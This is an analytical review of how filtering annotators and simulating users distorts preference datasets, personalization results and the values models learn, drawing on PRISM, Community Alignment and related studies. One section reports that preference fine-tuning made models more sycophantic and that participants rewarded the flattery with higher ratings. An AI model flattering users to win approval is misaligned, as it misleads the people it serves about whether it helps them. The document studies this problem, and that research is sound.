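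Zollo and colleagues selected the ten models for performing well on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response labeled as better. This resembles hiring annotators for agreement. Because the weights are never negative, the selection also limits which users can be simulated. If all ten models score response A above response B, every simulated user prefers A. Zollo and colleagues offer these users as a challenging environment for developing methods, and don't claim that they closely resemble people.

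Researchers still use populations like this one. *PAFO* (2026) tests personalized reward models on 100 users made in the same way. Its other dataset has 500 simulated users but only five preference types. Every user in both datasets has 20 examples, so there are no light or heavy users to compare.

Only 35% of the 63 studies reviewed in *Whose Personae?* (2025) explicitly discussed whether their profiles were representative, and 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population." Choosing profiles more carefully can help. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) resampled its profiles to match a human population and reduced the average mismatch by 50% with one language model and 45% with another, compared with existing public profiles. Profiles drawn at random from the same pool did about as well as the whole pool, which suggests the extra improvement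 from resampling came from matching the population, not from the number of profiles.

But matching age and gender may not be enough. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *MetaPersona* that researchers lack a principled way to choose which attributes to include in a profile, so a simulated population can still misrepresent the traits that drive people's behavior.

### What PRISM-X's participants preferred

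PRISM-X tested personalization on the people whose preferences the models had learned. The 530 participants whom Kirk and colleagues brought back after two years were born in 52 countries. Each of them compared four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B;
- the same model after preference fine-tuning on pooled PRISM data;
- a version fine-tuned on the same data that also learned ten artificial tokens for each participant;
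- a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters that received the participant's demographics in its prompt, in some cases with a summary of their preferences.

Participants had four rounds of conversations, covering a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they sent one opening prompt to all four models and picked the best response. They then talked to each model for a few minutes, ranked and rated the models, and stated how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

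| Model | Picked after one response | Rating compared with generic model (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personalized prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, but most of the improvement came from pooled data. Adapting to the individual added only 1.5 points to the average rating. That gain was statistically significant, but the difference in final rankings was not, and the differences in opening choices and prices were borderline.

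Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalized, since it was trained on data from the same people, who may have returned to similar topics. The experiment also tested only users whose data was in the training set, so the 1.5-point gain doesn't apply to new users.

In Kirk and colleagues' study, personalized prompting did worse than no personalization, whereas responses that used participants' written instructions won 61.9% of comparisons in Shenfeld and colleagues' simulation. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Kirk and colleagues caution that they didn't optimize their prompts and that prompting probably works better with stronger models.

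Response length explains much of the ranking. Each additional 100 characters in an opening response raised its odds of being picked by 57%, and the fine-tuned models wrote longer responses. After adjusting for length, the pooled model had no clear advantage over the generic one in opening choices, and prompting no longer had a clear disadvantage. The personalized fine-tuned model still had a small advantage, with 14% higher odds than the generic model.

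Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flattery and excessive agreement. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 scored them 0.5 points higher for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings for both traits. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher. A high rating after a few minutes may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model serves someone well over months.

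### Who came back

Kirk and colleagues describe the returning group as demographically similar to the original one. This is true of gender and broadly true of ethnicity, but their comparison of the two groups implies large differences in return rates.

| Group in the original study | Participants | Returned | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,500 | 530 | 35% |
| Aged 18–24 | 297 | 79 | 27% |
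| Aged 55–64 | 197 | 96 | 49% |
| Students | 191 | 53 | 28% |
| Retired people | 104 | 48 | 46% |
| Born in Asia | 60 | 14 | 23% |
| Born in Africa | 118 | 49 | 42% |
| Did not complete secondary school | 43 | 5 | 12% |

The loss of less educated people is especially serious because so few took part originally. Five people are too few to show how a model works for this group.

All 530 people who returned judged all four models, so the comparison between models is fair for them. The results could differ for the 970 who didn't return. If those 970 would have rated the personalized fine-tuned model an average of 3.2 points below the generic model, its average advantage across all 1,500 people would disappear. Its advantage over the pooled fine-tuned model would disappear if they would have rated it only 0.8 points below that model. The benefit of fine-tuning is therefore much less sensitive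 to attrition than the benefit of adapting to individuals.

The change in age mix is probably a minor problem. People under 35 made up 50% of the original group and 42% of those who returned. If the gain from fine-tuning differed by 5 points between younger and older people, this change would move the average by about 0.4 points. Differences that demographics don't capture could matter more. For example, people who enjoyed talking to the models in 2023 may have been more willing to return.

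The people who returned had also started using language models more. In 2023, 5% used them daily and 19% had never used one. By 2025, 32% used them daily and only 2% had never used one. Their stated preferences were more stable. 92% agreed that the instructions they wrote in 2023 still represented them, although 47% edited them when given the chance. Nobody knows whether the preferences of the 970 people who did not return were as stable.

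### Simulated versions of the same people

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, stated values and written instructions. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's four conversations, and in the other, after holding its own. The table compares both sets of rankings with the participants' own rankings in 1,855 matched rounds. The human baseline compares each participant's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same round.

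| Measure | People | Simulated users reading human conversations | Simulated users holding their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same favorite model as the participant | 69% | 40% | 32% |
| Rank correlation with the participant (Kendall's τ) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Ranked the first model shown as best | 24% | 34% | 45% |
| Ranked the last model shown as best | 29% | 15% | 7% |

A τ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a τ of 1 means the same order every time. At 0.22, a simulated user and the real person order about 61% of model pairs the same way.

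The human baseline may be slightly high, since people gave their ratings and rankings in the same sitting. But the simulated users also compare poorly with a much simpler method, making the same prediction for everyone. The published odds ratios imply that people ranked the personalized fine-tuned model best in about a third of rounds, so always naming that model would match people's favorites about as often as the simulated users who held their own conversations did. By the same rough calculation, predicting the average ranking for everyone would produce a τ of about 0.22, the same as the simulated users who read the real conversations. Those users were somewhat better at picking favorites, matching people's choices 40% of the time.

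The simulated users' average scores for the four models correlated with people's at 0.99 and 0.98, but a high correlation is easy to get with only four models. The simulated users who read human conversations also reversed the order of the top two models, and comparing those two shows whether adapting to individuals helps.

An accurate average can also be a poor guide to individual preferences. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for individual users and found that these rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. Another scoring method gave 0.43, so part of the apparent disagreement may come from how they estimated the rankings.

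The researchers randomized the order of the models, so position bias mostly cancels out in the averages, but it remains a problem for predicting an individual's choices. Showing each pair in both orders, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, reduces this bias.

The simulated users also talked about different topics, favoring familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or UK immigration. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to safety training that makes models avoid starting such conversations. The simulation filtered out topics on which people disagree strongly, without any explicit rule to do so. Simulated users also resembled one another much more than real people did, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing.

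The simulated users also flattered the models more than people did, and often repeated details from their profiles. Sycophancy by the user predicted more sycophancy in the model's next message in human conversations, but less in simulated ones. A developer who used these simulated users to study how flattery builds up would get the direction of this effect wrong.

Kirk and colleagues simulated users with a simple prompt and GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models, so better simulated users are surely possible. But they could check simulated users only against people who returned, and even a good match there wouldn't show that the simulation works for the 970 who didn't. This matters because researchers might want to use simulated users to replace those 970 people, whose profiles are in PRISM.

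### Satisfaction that model judges couldn't predict

Balepur and colleagues found similar problems with a research assistant called MyScholarQA. It infers a researcher's interests from a set of papers, suggests ways to tailor its answer to a question, and writes a report with citations.

They first tested it on synthetic users built from the publications of computer scientists. Language-model judges chose its personalized suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time. In an early trial, however, five real users liked both kinds about equally, at around 60%.

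The team then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each. Participants brought five papers and three questions of their own and were satisfied with 73% of what the system produced. Their complaints revealed nine common problems that the offline tests had missed, including profiles that exaggerated the user's expertise and suggestions that narrowed the question too much.

Finally, the researchers asked four language models to predict which outputs users had disliked. They matched each disliked output with two that the same person had liked, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than this, even when given definitions of each problem and six examples.

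The test was deliberately hard, because one of the two liked outputs was the one most similar in style to the disliked output. Balepur and colleagues also note that a different prompt, or a judge trained on more data, might do better. Their real users were also selected, since all 21 were paid freelancers who had shown in a survey that they knew this kind of tool, and 19 already used OpenAI's version. People new to such tools might have had different complaints.

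## Whose values the trained model reflects

Besides distorting measured gains, filters can change the values a model learns in preference fine-tuning, but only if four things happen:

1. Groups of people prefer different responses.
2. The filter changes how much of the data comes from each group.
3. The reward model picks up the change. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, so the language model itself has to pick it up.
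4. Fine-tuning carries the change into what the model writes.

People clearly disagree about responses, and training on different people's judgments can change a model. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Companies know whom they removed but rarely publish how those people would have chosen, and the training experiments below compare groups that researchers picked, rather than the people a filter kept and removed.

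### Who took part in PRISM

Many of the studies discussed so far reuse PRISM. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked every rating to a detailed profile of the rater, so researchers can compare groups. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries and living in 38, through Prolific. Participants described themselves in a survey and then held up to six conversations with AI models. The planned split was two on any subject, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Up to four of the 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100.

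Prolific could supply census-matched samples only for the UK and the US. The researchers recruited at least 300 people in each country, matched by age, gender and ethnicity, although the samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas meant to give each region of the world a similar number of participants.

The sample is still mostly White (65%), 59% of participants have a university degree, and 59% are native English speakers. Only 31 of the 1,500 gave their religion as Islam and five as Hinduism, and 94% of participants from the Middle East are from Israel. Muslims and Hindus are scarce because of who uses Prolific, the English requirement and the two large Western samples, not because a rule excluded them. Five people are too few to show what Hindus prefer, and weighting their answers more heavily wouldn't help much.

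Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models separately for different regions. A small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. These shifts are weak evidence that the regions have different preferences. Only 60 participants were born in Asia, and even rankings based on 100 randomly drawn people were so noisy that the top ten models looked about equally popular. A model can also rank lower in one group because its members ask about different things. Older participants, for example, talked more about elections and travel.

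### Letting one group choose for everyone

Does it matter whose ratings decide which model everyone gets? Training a new model on each group's ratings was beyond the scope of the project, so Kirk and colleagues let different groups choose among the 21 existing models:

1. They drew a random panel of US participants. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative sample. Others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.
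2. They averaged the panel's ratings of each model's opening responses and picked the model with the highest average.
3. They calculated that model's average rating among the whole US sample, and separately among people who weren't men, people who weren't white and people under 45.
4. They repeated this with many random panels, to see how often each kind of panel chose well.

They also ran a version that replaced ratings with how often people picked a model when they saw it, and they repeated the experiment with the UK sample. The results were similar.

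Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Panels of men served the whole US sample worse than representative panels of the same size. Drawing a panel from a single group tended to make people outside that group less satisfied.

Unusually, panels of white people appeared to serve the US sample as a whole slightly better than representative panels did, but they left people who weren't white worse off. This can happen when one group is large. If 70% of a population is white, and a panel's choice raises white people's ratings by 1 point and lowers everyone else's by 2, the average still rises by 0.1 points. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the all-white panel was an improvement.

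No matter who chose the model, many people would have preferred a different one. The most popular model in the US sample was people's top choice in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared, usually with three other models.

The experiment is a limited test of participant filters. Panels came from the same few hundred people whose satisfaction the researchers measured, so a representative panel of 100 was partly choosing for itself. The results also can't separate differences in preferences from differences in what people asked about. Finally, choosing among finished models differs from training one. A small change in the panel's ratings may leave the winner unchanged or replace it with a very different model, whereas in training the same change might alter the model's behavior only a little.

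### How recruitment changed the mix at Meta

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected for Meta, shows in unusual detail how recruitment and quality checks affect who supplies the data. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. The researchers told annotators to rely on their own opinions and not on what the company might value.

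The team wanted annotators to resemble each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, education and ethnicity. It gave the hiring company target figures, missed them and then ran a second round of recruitment to reduce the gaps. Even so, 69% of the Indian annotators were men. In the US, 77% of annotators had at least completed post-secondary education, and only 8% had a secondary education or less. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

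Even this multilingual project filtered annotators by their English. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain some of their choices in English so that the hiring company's managers could check their work. During the main collection phase, the team removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor explanations. A Hindi speaker with clear preferences but weak written English could therefore be kept out at the start, or be more likely to fail the checks later.

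The 350 or more people removed for failing quality checks were about 9% of all annotators, if the final count of 3,603 excludes them. Even if they had chosen a given kind of response 20 percentage points more often than everyone else, removing them would have moved the average by less than 2 points. Recruitment probably affected the mix of opinions more than these removals did.

To correct the imbalance, Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of annotators in each country that was balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't balance it by education and didn't try to balance it by politics. Among all US annotators, 33% called themselves left-leaning and 17% right-leaning. In the balanced subset, the figures were 34% and 14%, so the correction slightly widened the gap. It is doubtful that the subset is more representative than the full sample on any question that divides left and right,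 though a developer who checked only age, gender and ethnicity would think it was.

### When the responses are too similar

Changing who judges the responses has little effect if they barely differ, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a survey and a set of training experiments.

For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and chose among four responses to each. One response was a Llama model's usual answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension.

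Most prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

In all five countries, people's choices varied widely but averaged near the middle of two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented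 answers in Hindi.

The 41% figure is the share of people whose scores were at least as secular-rational and as focused on self-expression as the lowest model scores, so the other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers. The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the Llama model's usual answer, which may exaggerate the mismatch.

Some of the variation between people is noise, because each person saw only about seven prompts per dimension. If everyone had picked at random among the three selected responses, their average scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale. But noise can't explain why the models leaned so consistently in one direction.

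This lean affects preference data because developers usually ask people to choose among responses that such models wrote. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional response for 15% of prompts on average and a survival-oriented one for 30%. When they instead asked the model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

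The training experiments used PRISM's prompts, but GPT-4o replaced the human annotators and always chose the response that better fitted one particular value. This is like keeping only annotators who agree completely on that value, a far more extreme filter than any real hiring test. The table shows how often GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers as fitting the value better than the original model's, where 50% would mean no change. The trained model is Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then direct preference optimization.

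| Value that GPT-4o favored | Trained on PRISM's original responses | Trained on deliberately varied responses |
|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Even unanimous judges changed the model only modestly with PRISM's original responses, so an ordinary participant filter would presumably change it less. The same judges had a large effect when the responses varied more.

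Who the annotators are therefore matters more when they choose among more varied responses. Community Alignment offered such responses, so its annotators' political and educational skew could affect a trained model more than the same skew would in an ordinary dataset. In the experiment, GPT-4o both made the choices and scored the results, so the findings don't show how much a model would learn from real people, who are less consistent.

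### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on the judgments of real groups. They recruited people through Prolific and removed roughly a quarter of them, for reasons that included failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes and giving the same rating on every question. This left 1,095 participants, about half in the US and half in Germany.

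Participants rated 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

Some groups gave different ratings, but the gaps are smaller than the published percentages make them sound. The finding that men rated responses "18% less toxic" means their odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. By the same calculation, if half of White participants found a response emotionally aware, 59% of Black participants would, and if half of liberals did, 56% of conservatives would. Country made no significant difference to any of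 the five ratings.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. They used direct preference optimization and the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and the table shows the average difference across the seven models.

| Groups compared | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
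| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity score, from 0 to 1 | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Share of responses scored as emotionally aware | 4.9 points higher |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Share of responses scored as emotionally aware | 4.6 points higher |

All three differences were statistically significant. Training on everyone's ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, and replacing men's ratings with women's changed it by about a seventh as much. Training on everyone's ratings also raised emotional awareness by 8.3 points, and the two differences in emotional awareness were more than half as large as that gain.

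However, a filter rarely replaces one group with another. If the effect is proportional to a group's share of the ratings, a filter that cut women from 50% to 40% of annotators would raise the toxicity score by only 0.0035.

It is also unclear why the models differed. Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Generous ratings alone shouldn't cause this, because direct preference optimization learns from which of two responses people rated higher. If someone adds a point to every rating, their preferred response stays the same. If a pair combines ratings from different people, differences in generosity mostly add noise. The groups' values could explain the result only if the groups ranked responses differently, and average ratings can't show whether they did.

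For the same reason, a filter that leaves a stricter group of annotators may flip many "harmful" or "harmless" labels, as in the PluriHarms simulations, without changing the preference pairs much.

Chance may also explain some of the gaps. Using seven models makes the result less dependent on any one model, but all seven learned from the same participants. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and a different 138 Black participants might have produced a different gap. Training models on random halves of the same group would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

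A model that GPT-4o-mini scored lower may still have served its group well. Conservatives, for example, might have preferred the model trained on conservatives' ratings. Ali and colleagues checked the scores against two experts' judgments of 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but that agreement doesn't show what each group of participants would have thought.

*PLURAL* (2026) turns answers to a survey of values in 92 countries into artificial preference data. Its first release has about 500,000 examples for 20 countries. Training on these examples brought models closer to the target countries' survey profiles, reducing the average error by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' responses more representative of their national values. This is good evidence that preference data can make a model's responses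 better reflect a population's values. But these examples were designed to convey differences in values, and ordinary preference data might do so less clearly.

### Keeping or dropping disagreement

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters by training models on the same toxicity ratings, combined differently each time. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed around 85% of the time.

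| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each response | 0.229 |
| The most common rating for each response | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

In this experiment, keeping every rating when raters disagreed reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the most common rating, and about six times as much as requiring full agreement. Both differences were larger than the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

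The full-agreement result is hard to interpret because the rule left only about 260 of the 1,761 responses. Training on 260 responses chosen at random would show how much of the loss came from less data. Using every rating also gave the model about three times as many labels as using only the most common one.

Comparing average ratings with most common ratings is fairer, since both methods give each response one label. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 4 for toxicity, the most common rating is 1 and the average is 2, so only the average reflects the dissenter's rating. Using averages reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than using the most common ratings, which suggests that the minority's ratings contained useful information.

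Lin and colleagues, by contrast, improved their chatbots by dropping comparisons with small reward gaps. They used a different filter and judged general response quality, so both results could be right. Neither experiment shows whether the people in the minority preferred the model that learned from their ratings.

### Individual differences, base models and written rules

There is a lot of evidence that people within a group differ widely, and one might object that this makes differences between groups too small to matter. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, preferences varied widely within each country, but the two value dimensions didn't explain significant differences between countries. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each of their groups and got values between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In PluriHarms, the demographic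 and personal traits that predicted harm ratings explained only about 2% of the variation.

This is a good reason to expect little effect from a filter that changes only the demographic mix. Suppose a population is half women and half men, and 55% of the women and 45% of the men prefer response A. Removing half of the men raises A's support from 50% to 51.7%. But a filter can also select people by their opinions. The hiring test in the earlier example, with pass rates of 60% and 40%, raised A's support by about 10 points, and such a test can do so without changing the mix of men and women. This kind of filter has more to select on when individuals differ widely. The objection therefore applies to filters that mainly change demographics, but not to tests of agreement with the developer.

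The base model may matter more than the annotators. All 21 models in the survey leaned toward the same values in English, although they came from different developers. They may have learned this from similar training text, similar annotators or similar company policies, and the survey doesn't show which. The models expressed other values when simply asked for diverse responses, so they had learned about those values but rarely expressed them by default.

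The formula for preference fine-tuning shows how the base model and the filter interact. Suppose a base model gives a grieving user a religious reply 1% of the time and a secular one 99% of the time. The population is evenly split between the two, but the same hiring test favors people who prefer the religious reply, which adds 0.41 to the reward difference. The best possible trained model then gives the religious reply 37% of the time if the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak (β = 0.1), but only 1.5% of the time if it is strong (β = 1).

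Even with the weak penalty, the reward model first has to learn that people prefer the religious reply. If a developer samples four responses per prompt from the starting model, only about 4% of these sets will include a religious one, so the filter would have few comparisons through which to affect the model.

A developer's written rules can also override what annotators prefer. PRISM participants rated responses with stock refusal phrases about 9 points lower on a 100-point scale, after accounting for length and several other features, but developers still train models to refuse some requests. On those requests, replacing the annotators may change how politely a model refuses but not whether it refuses.

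Detailed guidelines can also reduce disagreement between annotators. PRISM and Community Alignment collected people's own opinions, so their data probably show larger differences than a company would see if its annotators followed such guidelines. For example, if the guidelines require medical answers to recommend seeing a doctor, annotators who find this advice patronizing should still choose the answer that includes it.

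## Reporting and correcting for who was removed

A developer that filters participants usually knows how many it removed and often still has their answers. With that information, the developer or an outsider can measure some of the resulting bias and correct part of it.

### Counting people at every stage

Medical researchers already publish such counts. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline for reporting randomized trials, calls for a flow diagram and, for each group, the number of people assigned, treated and analyzed, with reasons for every loss and exclusion. A preference dataset would need counts for a few more stages, such as applying, passing the hiring test, starting work, finishing, and passing the quality checks.

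*Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) comes close to this. It reports collecting 3,463 submissions from 2,818 Mechanical Turk workers and lists the reasons for excluding some of them.

| Reason for exclusion | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Worker reported being confused or doing the task wrong | 544 |
| More than two of five control questions wrong | 359 |
| First language not English | 71 |
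| Less than 3.5 minutes spent on the task | 53 |
| Sum of these reasons | 1,027 |
| Total the researchers reported | 1,035 |

Readers can use the table to check each rule's possible effect. The language rule removed about 2% of submissions, so even if the excluded workers' answers differed from everyone else's by 40 points, removing them changed the average by less than 1 point. The table also includes eight exclusions with no stated reason. Because it counts submissions, it doesn't show how many of the 2,818 people remained.

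Documentation standards for AI researchers don't always require counts of the people removed. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) has dataset creators state whether their data are a sample from a larger set. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023), a template for data from online platforms, includes the more direct questions "Have users been excluded? Why and by what criteria?" A developer could answer these without giving the number of people each rule removed.

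Many papers don't mention exclusions. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (Ramírez and colleagues, 2021) examined 171 papers. About 90% gave the number of participants, but only 22% to 32% explicitly reported excluded participants and discarded data, and 10% reported dropouts. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers on language technology. The share that mentioned filtering after collection was 28% in 2018–2021 and 24% in 2022–2025.

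The decline doesn't prove that reporting got worse. Crowdsourcing, where filtering is common, fell from 47% to 25% of tasks over the same period, and some of the papers that don't mention filtering may not have used any. Readers can't tell those papers from ones that filtered participants without reporting it, so a developer who removed nobody should report that zero participants were removed.

Medical researchers are also most likely to leave out what happened before people joined a trial. *A review of reporting of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs* found a complete flow diagram in 64 of 133 trials. Reporting was much better for the stages after people joined, and only about half the trials gave the number who failed the entry criteria. A preference dataset with the same gap would not report how many people failed the hiring test.

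Counts are cheap and raise few privacy concerns, but they can't show whether the people removed would have chosen differently.

### Testing on the people who were removed

If the developer still has those people's answers, it can train one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, then test both on filtered and unfiltered people. Suppose a filter keeps 60% of people and the models predict their choices with these invented accuracies:

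| | Tested on people kept | Tested on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on people kept | 70% | 64% |
| Trained on everyone | 69% | 67% |

Studies usually publish the 70% figure. The same model scores 64% on everyone, so the published figure overstates its accuracy for the population by 6 points. Adding the other people's data lowers accuracy by 1 point, to 69%, for those who passed the filter, but raises it by 3 points, to 67%, for the population. A developer who looked only at the left column would choose the filtered model, even though it is less accurate for the population.

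The same table implies that accuracy for the people removed is (64 − 0.6 × 70) / 0.4 = 55% with the filtered model and 64% with the unfiltered model.

Some of those people may have been guessing, which pulls any model's score toward 50%. If a quarter of them guessed, the two models' accuracies for the rest would be about 57% and 69%. Guessing therefore makes the filtered model look worse for these people than it is, but it doesn't change which model works better for them. Comparing two models on the same people is therefore safer than comparing two groups of people.

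The developer should set aside the test participants before applying the filter, so that neither model has trained on them. The unfiltered dataset is also larger, so training a third model on a random subset of it, the same size as the filtered dataset, would show how much of the difference comes from quantity. Winter tested three of the four combinations of training and test data for recommender systems, but didn't test how models trained on all users perform for heavy users alone.

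The test can't include people who never gave any answers. If a hiring test screened them out, the developer would have to pay a random sample of the rejected applicants to judge the same responses that the accepted applicants judged. One choice from each of 400 rejected applicants would be enough to estimate a model's accuracy for this group to within about 5 percentage points.

### Averages for the right population

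A personalization study can report its gain separately for people with different lengths of history, and then weight the results by how common those people are among actual users. In this invented example, nobody in the test contributed training data:

| Earlier ratings | Share of people tested | Share of the service's users | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 10% | 60% | −1 point |
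| 5–49 | 30% | 30% | 2 points |
| 50 or more | 60% | 10% | 5 points |

The average gain is 3.5 points among the people tested but only 0.5 among the service's users. Publishing the separate rows also helps readers interested in a different population. A school that expects mostly newcomers would see that the method is likely to make results worse.

The shares in the third column have to come from usage records, which companies rarely publish. Each row also needs data from its own participants rather than truncated records from heavy users.

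Researchers should also report results separately for seen and unseen users. Results for seen users are mainly useful if the developer regularly retrains the model on its customers' data.

Within each row, the average should be over people, because some people are much more active than others. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, according to Zhang and colleagues.

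Developers can also weight the training data, but it is better to start with the evaluation. In experiments on health data, *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) found that weighting the evaluation made a larger and more consistent difference than weighting the training data.

### Weighting people by their chance of being kept

Inverse-probability weighting weights each remaining person by 1 divided by their chance of being kept. Someone with a 25% chance counts as four people, standing in for three similar people the filter removed.

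Suppose 1,000 people apply for annotation work and take a language test. Whether they pass depends on their first language but not on whether they prefer response A or B.

| | Native speakers | Second-language speakers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who prefer A | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| People who pass | 400 (80%) | 200 (40%) | 600 |
| People who pass and prefer A | 240 | 60 | 300 |
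| Weight | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 | |
| Weighted number who prefer A | 300 | 150 | 450 |

Among those who pass, 50% prefer A. Weighting their answers gives the correct figure, 45%. To train a reward model with these weights, the developer multiplies each preference pair's log σ term by the annotator's weight divided by the number of pairs that annotator judged. If each annotator judged one pair, weighting changes the fitted reward difference from 0 to ln(450/550), or −0.20, which is the value for all applicants.

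A developer who doesn't know the pass rates can instead weight each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the data. Here the weights are 0.75 and 1.5, which have the same effect because only their ratio matters. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested these weights in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* by simulating two equally common types of annotator, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive. They deleted half of the labels from the more likely group, then duplicated the remaining half. Classifiers trained on the duplicated data estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as classifiers trained on the original balanced data.

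A standard accuracy score hardly differed between the datasets, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed both the problem and the improvement. For hate speech, which was much rarer, duplication clearly helped only on the most disputed tweets.

Weighting did well in the simulation because Eckman and colleagues deleted labels at random within a group, so the remaining labels resembled the missing ones. With a real filter, they may differ. Suppose second-language speakers who prefer A are also more likely to pass the language test, so that 90 of the 200 who pass prefer A instead of 60. The true figure is still 45%, but the unweighted estimate is now 55% and the weighted one 52.5%, so weighting by first language removes only a quarter of the error.

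*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result in a case where researchers knew the score without filtering. It examines how tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful change when researchers keep only the problems the model solved. The score was 50.7% on all problems and about 58% on the solved ones. Weighting by the number of reasoning steps closed 23% of this gap, and a more flexible version closed 34%. The study filtered problems rather than people, but the lesson also applies to filtering participants, because the weights could correct only for the characteristic the researchers had measured.

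Feedback from a chatbot's users has the same problem. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) notes that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave feedback, and weights the results by how common each topic is among all conversations. This assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. If they aren't, the weights may have no effect. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied on each topic, but dissatisfied users respond twice as often. The feedback then shows 67% satisfaction on each topic, and so 67% overall, however the topics are weighted.

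Weighting cannot restore a group that the filter removed entirely. If every second-language speaker fails, the remaining 400 people show 60% support for A, and no second-language speakers are left to weight more heavily. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), a hiring study, notes that this kind of weighting works only if the selection process has some noise, so that people unlikely to pass sometimes do. A benchmark that requires 50 ratings has no such noise, because everyone below the minimum is always excluded.

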